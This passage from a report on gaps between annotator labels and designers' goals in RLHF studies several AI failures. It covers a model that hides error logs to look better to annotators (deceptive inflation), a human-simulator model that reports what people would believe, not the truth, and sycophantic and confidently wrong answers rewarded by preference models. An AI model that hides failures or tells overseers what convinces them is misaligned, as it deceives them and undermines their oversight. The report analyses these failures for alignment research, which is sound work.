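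Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains in which people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He suggests that inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Preference data covers both kinds of case. When annotators check whether a summary names the correct winner of a match, designers can safely treat wrong labels as slips. Mistakes are much harder to identify when annotators judge advice about a career or a marriage.

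### When annotators see only part of what happened

Labels can also mislead when annotators want what the designers want, as happened with the simulated robotic hand that people judged from flat images. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of such cases. It assumes that an annotator sees records of what the AI did, forms beliefs about what actually happened, and prefers the record that suggests the better outcome. Given enough comparisons, RLHF learns how good each outcome looks to the annotator and trains the policy to maximize that.

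They define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better than the best one while causing annotators to overestimate its results by more on average. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.
- Overjustification means that the policy reduces how much annotators underestimate its results, but achieves worse results. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

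Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. If RLHF then prefers a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't among those it prefers, at least one of the two failures must occur.

In their worked example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. The annotator sees only a log, which shows just the drivers whether the agent stopped after installing them or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

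Suppose CUDA installs half the time, and an annotator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The annotator then values that log at −2, halfway between the values of a hidden failure (−5) and stopping early (1). An openly reported failure has a value of −4, so hiding the failure makes the log look better to the annotator even though the true result is worse. The table gives average values for this case and for one in which installation rarely works and the annotator is very suspicious.

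| Agent's strategy | True value, 50% success and 50% suspicion | Apparent value | True value, 10% success and 90% suspicion | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, RLHF selects hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a cover-up to the annotator. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that the annotator can see but that will probably fail, which is called overjustification. Even moderate suspicion doesn't prevent hiding, because with these values hiding an error looks better than reporting it unless the annotator's suspicion exceeds 83%.

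A reward model could reproduce these labels perfectly and still not represent what the designers want. The annotators share the designers' goals and are not careless, so more diligent annotators reading the same log would not solve the problem.

Designers could try to correct for what annotators don't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, including the two cases above. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. When the researchers gave the learning algorithm the annotator's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

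It failed in the first case in the table because many different sets of values fit the same labels, even when the annotator's beliefs are known. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. The annotator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the annotator thinks each is. If the annotator considers them equally likely, adding 10 to the value of success with error messages turned off and subtracting 10 from the value of ordinary success would not change any predicted label. A policy trained on those values would turn off error messages. To rule out such values, designers need information from outside the labels, such as full records of some installations or a rule that hiding errors never deserves a bonus.

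### Reporting the truth or predicting what people will believe

The same gap appears when designers train a model to answer questions about things they can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks good. The prediction model would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

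Designers could train the model to answer using simple scenarios in which people know what happened. Two very different models would pass that training. The "direct translator" works out what is happening and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video. Their answers are identical whenever people can judge the video correctly, but differ when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

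Labelling mistakes give the human simulator a lower training loss than the direct translator. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training scenarios, the direct translator has 10 answers marked wrong and the human simulator has none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even with perfect labels. The two models then have equal training loss, so which one training finds depends on something other than the labels.

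A reward model is in a similar position, except that designers deliberately train it to predict human judgments. The more faithfully it compresses its labels, the closer it is to a human simulator. This does no harm on questions that annotators can judge well, but when a long proof contains a subtle error, a faithful reward model scores the proof by how convincing it would look to an annotator.

Favoring simpler models does not reliably help here either. One proposal was to reward models whose answers vary more with the prediction model's internal state, in the hope that this would force them to translate it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a model could instead use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without translating it.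 If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the state, this trick is also simpler than translating it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, since training might still happen to favour the honest model. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

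### What should the labels be compared with?

If checking labels requires an outside standard, someone has to choose it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible meanings of "what people want". These can lead to different answers to the same request, for example when a user asks an assistant to confirm that a business plan is ready to send to a bank, but the plan contains a serious arithmetic error.

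| Target | What it means | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Do what the user literally asks | Confirm that the plan is ready |
| Expressed intentions | Do what the user means | Check the plan and report the error |
| Revealed preferences | Do what the user's past behaviour favours | Praise the plan, if the user usually responds well to praise |
| Informed preferences | Do what the user would want if rational and well informed | Report the error, and help hide it if the user would still want that |
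| Interests | Do what is objectively good for the user | Report the error, and perhaps advise against the loan |
| Values | Do what is morally right, as the user or society defines it | Report the error and refuse to help mislead the bank |

Preference labels most resemble revealed preferences, although the person choosing is usually an annotator, not the user. Gabriel sees advantages in aligning AI with revealed preferences, since a system can observe the relevant data and economists have long studied such preferences. But people sometimes prefer things that harm them, or want to restrict or hurt others. They also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may have learned to ask for little. And observed choices provide little information about rare situations such as emergencies.

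Gabriel's more basic objection is that facts about what people choose don't determine what a system ought to do. Armstrong and Mindermann relate their theorem to the same problem, David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Gabriel favours values as the target because they can combine a user's wishes with limits that protect the user and other people. Since reasonable people disagree about values, Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles, such as building on widely accepted human rights or asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to apply. It defines values instead as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else, so that researchers can ask people about particular choices.

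In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether annotators express personal preferences at all. Annotators usually answer a question such as "Which response follows the instructions better?" To answer it, they judge how well each response meets a standard, which they can do without personally preferring the better one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standard should come from the system's role. A general assistant should meet the norms of a good assistant, which include respecting the user's values, admitting uncertainty about them and refusing to harm others.

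This account explains how a label can be wrong. A preference for padding would be as valid as any other if annotators were only reporting their tastes, but it is a mistake if they are judging helpfulness and the padding helps no one. The standard itself is hard to settle, however, because people can disagree about what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. When people can't reach an actual agreement, they suggest using the norms people would hypothetically accept, though it is unclear who would decide what those are.

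### The case for preferences

Preferences are practical because designers can collect them without first writing down what a good answer is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for limited tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against length when helping with mathematics homework.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem also gives anyone who accepts its assumptions a strong reason to build an AI system's goals out of people's preferences. It assumes that each person and the system have consistent preferences of the kind expected utility theory requires, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject some of these assumptions, including that each person can rank all outcomes on one scale. The theorem concerns preferences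 over outcomes among people who share the same beliefs about the world. Even if its assumptions hold, an annotator's quick choice between two texts, perhaps made under a false belief, is at best indirect evidence of those preferences.

Accountability may be the better argument for using annotator preferences. If a company claims that people find its assistant's answers more helpful than a rival's, anyone can recruit new people and check. A claim that the assistant meets the norms of its role is harder to test, particularly if the company wrote the norms. Preferences also come from people other than the designers, so the designers have some chance of discovering their own mistakes. This protection is limited because the company chooses the annotators, writes their instructions and selects the answers they compare.

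The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still collect human judgments, but treat them as evidence about a standard. When those judgments conflict with the standard, a defender of preferences would doubt the standard first, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask whether the annotators were well placed to judge. They give the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, where giving more weight to the people affected may produce better labels than a majority vote. Research on how often annotators contradict each other and themselves gives some support to this caution.

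### Should designers' wishes prevail?

Measuring an annotation gap means taking the designers' intended goals as the reference point, but does not show that those goals are good.

When designers hire annotators to apply a clear standard, they can reasonably treat departures from it as errors. An example is when annotators are asked to choose the more accurate answer and choose the longer one instead. The case for treating a departure as an error is weaker when the standard itself is disputed, as with how an assistant should discuss religion, because the annotator may be expressing a view that many users share.

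Users have a claim too, since the assistant is supposed to serve them, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider other people's interests. Gabriel discusses one traditional answer, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people direct their own affairs unless they harm someone else. The principle would let a user choose a blunt or a gentle assistant, but not one that helps to defraud a bank. It does not settle what the assistant should do by default for users who haven't stated a preference.

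Designers also have their own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even companies with a public mission need to raise money, and warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a few developers build very powerful systems around their own goals. Suppose a company wants its assistant to flatter users because flattered users keep paying, but its annotators consistently prefer honest corrections. The labels then have a large bias toward honesty relative to the company's goals. The company could remove this bias with new instructions or annotators, but that would make its users worse off.

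## Studies of annotators: agreement with designers and with themselves

Designers can measure an annotation gap directly by labelling some of the same comparisons as their annotators and counting how often the choices match. Three early RLHF projects published these figures, which still give a rough idea of how closely paid annotators agree with the people who hire them.

### Agreement in three early projects

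In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Annotators on the 2019 project had rewarded copying, so this team supervised its annotators much more closely. New annotators practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

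In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues also selected annotators for InstructGPT partly for agreement with researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They picked workers for writing quality and did not filter them by agreement.

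| Project | Annotator and researcher | Two annotators | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from one baseline model | 77% | – | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 73% | 72% | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues | – | 73% | – |
| Bai and colleagues | 63% | – | – |

Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. In the summarization project, annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Anthropic's 63% is much lower, but part of the difference may not be an annotation gap, because the researchers deliberately left the standard open. For *HREF* (2024), a later study of general tasks, researchers tested 50 people, hired the best 16 and collected four labels per comparison. Average agreement was 67%, ranging from 60% to 74% depending on the type of task.

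When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons among themselves, without annotators, their agreement rose to about 95%. This may be the most informative figure. Discussion can create pressure to conform, but the increase suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from details someone had missed or questions the team had not settled. A researcher's first choice, like an annotator's, is therefore an imperfect measure of the intended goals.

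### What an agreement rate can hide

Suppose each comparison has an answer that the designers would choose after discussion, and that an annotator picks it 83% of the time and otherwise makes random mistakes. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 72\%$ of the time. A researcher who makes mistakes equally often also agrees with an annotator 72% of the time. So the figures for the summarization training data are about what we would expect if annotators and researchers had the same goals and made independent mistakes.

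If this explanation is correct, a majority of three annotators would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a single researcher 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the comparisons that several annotators had labelled, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Much of the error in the annotators' labels therefore seems to have been random.

But suppose a tenth of the comparisons contain something that misleads most annotators, such as a confident tone that hides a mistake. In these comparisons, annotators pick the wrong answer 83% of the time.

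| | One label is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 83% | 92% | Nearly always |
| Misleading comparisons | 17% | 8% | Almost never |

Two annotators still agree 72% of the time on both kinds of comparison, so their agreement rate doesn't show whether a confident tone is misleading them. Collecting more labels corrects the random errors but increases confidence in the systematic ones. Comparing annotators with researchers would reveal the systematic errors only if the researchers noticed them instead of being misled by the same tone.

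Bai and colleagues describe a real error of this kind. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Workers who never open the links can agree perfectly with each other and with a researcher who doesn't open them either.

Random errors also affect a reward model, but less seriously, because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If annotators who prefer an answer 60% of the time start clicking at random on half their comparisons, the observed rate falls to 55% and the score difference from 0.41 to 0.20. A reward model can also average out the errors of individual annotators. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, on about 320 comparisons that the researchers suspected were not representative.

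Agreement depends partly on difficulty, so keeping only annotators or comparisons with high agreement may not improve a reward model. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, people who discussed harder topics often got lower agreement scores. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that comparisons chosen for high agreement may teach a model only superficial features. In the summarization project, leaving out annotators who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and leaving out less confident labels made it worse.

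### When annotators follow the wrong instructions

High agreement with researchers also doesn't guarantee that labels match the designers' goals, because the labeling instructions may not match those goals. During InstructGPT's training, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues explain. An annotator who followed the training instructions would therefore have preferred some answers that the designers did not want. The team knew this, but they postponed the difficult design decisions involved in teaching a model when to refuse a request.

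Instructions to annotators can also produce unintended biases. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspect it hedged so much partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what a model knows, and the reward model had learned this preference.

Ouyang and colleagues discussed whose preferences they had aligned the model to. About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the labels. The researchers influenced those labels by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also influenced the labels, because their prompts determined what the contractors judged. The contractors could not see how a customer would use an answer, however. The researchers did not claim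 that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they noted that none represented everyone the model would affect.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" tested whether reward models had learned the habits of particular contractors. It divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new group, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels the models had trained on. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the whole pool. This helps if the pool's shared preferences match the designers' goals, but the reward models would also learn any biases the pool shares.

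### Do annotators have preferences to report?

The early projects treated disagreement mostly as a quality control problem. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether a label expresses a preference at all. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions, and the paper's conference listing describes measuring preferences as "a social science problem".

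People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers barely predicted what they said when asked again later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Respondents may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

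In other cases people do care about the subject but work out a preference only when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. Their answer depends on the wording or format of the question. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes work by Bansal and colleagues, who found significant conflicts of this kind between ratings and rankings among both human and AI annotators.

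Annotators can also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can answer sincerely and consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. If designers mistake this for a difference in values, they might train separate reward models for different people when they only needed a clearer question.

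Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a scale of up to 100 points. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
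| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on the rating |

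The table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because it includes only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also had to infer the cause of each inconsistency from the content. They define a non-attitude partly as a response to content that gives no basis for a preference, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting was almost certain to be classified as one. PRISM records scores, whereas most reward models learn from choices between answers. Someone who becomes stricter during the day may score an answer 20 points lower in the evening but still make the same choice between two answers.

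Estimates of how often annotators contradict themselves also vary widely. In the main results for PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) are inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs are. The larger set may include different answers to similar prompts, which an annotator could reasonably score differently. If so, the paper's estimate that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of such pairs is probably too high.

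### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

*PluriHarms* (2026) paid people on the recruitment site Prolific to rate the harmfulness of prompts that ranged from mild to clearly harmful. The annotators saw no AI answers, so their labels are judgments of requests, not preferences between answers. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

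Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in each theme where that person had rated at least five prompts:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The filter kept annotators whose ratio was below the median. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five of these annotators and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 out of 100 as the threshold. They then compared the results with votes by annotators drawn from the full pool.

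The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. According to an appendix, the verdict changes on 17 prompts when only the consistent annotators vote and on 11 when only the inconsistent ones do.

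The ratio may also not measure reliability well. An annotator who rates every prompt about weapons at 95 gets a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a history question from a request for bomb instructions gets a higher one. A filter that keeps the first and removes the second would favour people who condemn whole topics, which could help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as evidence that inconsistency biases labels toward permissiveness, but the filter could equally be biasing them toward strictness.

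A more direct test compared each annotator's ratings of the two prompts in three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. This is better evidence that wording matters, although it depends on very few prompts and on that researcher's judgment.

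Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They recommend that designers at least repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with 20 or more other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition can identify annotators who answer at random, but not those who are consistently swayed by a confident tone.

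### Changing the labels without changing the goals

Experiments can show more clearly how much a label depends on how designers collect it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught all participants the same goal and then changed how they labelled. Participants watched a delivery vehicle move around a grid. It lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short sections of different routes.

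Two people with this goal can reasonably disagree. One may prefer the route that earned more points in the section shown, while the other prefers the route with better decisions, even if those decisions have not earned points yet. Similarly, someone who judges by results would approve of buying a winning lottery ticket, while someone who judges the decision would call it a mistake. If a learning algorithm assumes that annotators judge one way when they judge the other, it can infer the wrong goal from honest labels.

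The researchers tried to move people toward one method or the other:

- **Showing the relevant number.** With about 40 people per group, displaying either the points earned or a measure of decision quality moved choices toward that method. Designers usually can't do this, because calculating these numbers requires already knowing the goal.
- **Training.** With 10 people per group, teaching either method also had a clear effect. When people then moved to a different game, they continued to judge by points earned, but training them to judge decisions had no measurable effect on their choices. The researchers suspect that this training was too tiring.
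- **Changing the question.** With nine people per group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but statistically significant effect compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not.

In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people significantly toward judging decisions. Getting people to judge more as intended didn't always produce a better reward model either. The researchers recovered the true goal less reliably from people trained to judge by points earned than from untrained people, perhaps because several goals fit the trained people's labels equally well.

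These results show that labels can change while the annotator's goal stays the same, so a consistent tendency in the labels may come from the question annotators were asked. They don't show how much wording matters when people compare chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should follow.

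Annotators' beliefs about the AI's abilities can also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver, but if an annotator chooses it, a mediocre driver may learn to take it and drive off the cliff.

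In an experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, one group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift out of its lane and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who saw the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who saw good driving ($p = 0.015$), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The crash may have changed what people believed about the car, as the researchers argue, or simply reminded them that driving is dangerous.

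They also simulated annotators who were right or wrong about how often an AI agent makes random moves near a cliff. Correct beliefs led to the best results when the agent moved at random 0%, 30% or 50% of the time. But at 10%, the agent did better when annotators wrongly assumed that it made no random moves. Accurate beliefs about the AI's abilities therefore seem useful, but don't guarantee the most useful labels.

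### Could working conditions bias a whole workforce?

If a video can shift annotators' labels, longer experiences at work might too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, first posted in July 2026 and revised in September, hypothesizes that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper includes a plan for an audit but no data from annotators. The evidence of psychological strain it reviews comes mainly from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare AI answers.

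The proposal helps separate two problems that shared working conditions can cause. One is a systematic shift, such as the move from 50% to 53% in the earlier example. Even if annotators all worked independently, stress could cause this 3-point shift by affecting 20% of labels and making annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer in those cases.

Shared conditions can also make annotators' errors correlated, which reduces the benefit of a large workforce. If annotators work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between labels within a group is $\rho$, the effective number of independent labels is the total divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labels from a thousand people are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. This makes the estimated choice rate less certain but doesn't bias it. More groups would reduce the uncertainty,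 but they would not remove the 3-point shift if all of them worked under the same stress. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it among RLHF annotators.

Companies that know who made each label and when could test the central prediction, that annotators increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material. They would have to account for changes in the prompts, the instructions and the models over the same period. Randomly assigning annotators to different workloads would be a clearer test.

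## Audits of preference datasets

A preference dataset contains thousands of choices and usually no reasons for them. Auditors compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones to find patterns in those choices. Designers learn most from an audit if they do it before training a reward model, because any pattern they find then must come from the data.

Some audits check preference labels with an existing reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used one to score the answers in five open datasets. In four of them, the chosen answer outscored the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The method finds pairs worth rechecking, and a smaller dataset built partly by dropping such pairs beat the best of the originals on key benchmarks. But if annotators prefer padded answers and the reward model scores them higher, the method will count labels that reward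 padding as correct.

### A regression on Anthropic's data

The best-known audit is from 2023, when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset, which is called HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or more assertive, or agreed better with the user's views. They then predicted the annotators' choices from these comparisons:

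$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of named features, so the weight $\alpha_i$ is how much having more of feature $i$ adds to an answer's score when everything else is equal.

Sharma and colleagues' regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest features. It remained so when the researchers left out parts of the data or one feature at a time, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some of these checks. Truthfulness also made annotators more likely to prefer an answer.

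No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can amplify an effect of that size. A 56% choice rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. At an optimization strength of 5, that difference would raise the share of answers with the feature from 50% to 77%.

The weight on matching the user reflects more than sycophancy, because GPT-4 had to choose which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, a meatless recipe matches their preferences and is also the better answer.

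### When the user is right

To separate good agreement from bad, an audit must also check whether the user's claim is valid. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge the validity of each user's claim and rate how far each answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments matched the majority verdict of human experts on about 92% of test items.

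They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The margins below are the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
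|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. So the 60% preference for agreement in this report's examples is realistic for the first two datasets, but only when correct and incorrect claims are counted together. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues studied, annotators rewarded agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena voters did the opposite.

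Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators' general liking for agreement is too simple an explanation for why models learn to flatter. They also point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward. The labels would then be correct, and the sycophancy would come from how the model learned from them.

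### What Anthropic's preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic calls a preference model. Its training data included the human choices they had audited, along with AI judgments about harmlessness. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with it to two kinds of truthful answer.

The preference model scored the agreeing answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparisons were hard on the corrections because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related preference model, and the brief corrections gave no details. The 95% figure may therefore reflect a preference for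 detail more than a preference for flattery.

Crowdworkers without internet access also chose between the agreeing answers and the explained corrections. They usually picked the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model had trouble with the same kind of question. We would expect this if the model had inherited its weakness from its training labels, but these crowdworkers did not supply those labels, so the match is only suggestive.

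Optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, the assistant repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem less often when the preference model picked the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are one cause of sycophancy among several.

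### Confident mistakes

Annotators may give weight to an authoritative tone because they like confidence for its own sake, or because they believe that confident answers are more accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the second possibility in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by instructing language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked factual errors, and were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves, including some from two further conditions that varied the complexity of the language.

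| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although those answers contained the most errors. A reward model that learned accuracy from their judgments would rank the three styles in reverse order of accuracy. The researchers' percentages are uncertain because they checked only about 60 answers per condition and knew what they were looking for. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors.

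A separate group rated the answers' overall quality. Their ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared quality ratings with ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the source material lowered it much less.

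The same experiment included answers to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also found more factual errors in them. Since the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, a bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of accuracy. So asking annotators about accuracy separately may not be enough to remove the influence of style.

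### Finding features without choosing them first

Sharma and colleagues could find only the biases they had thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that first finds the features and then determines which ones annotators prefer.

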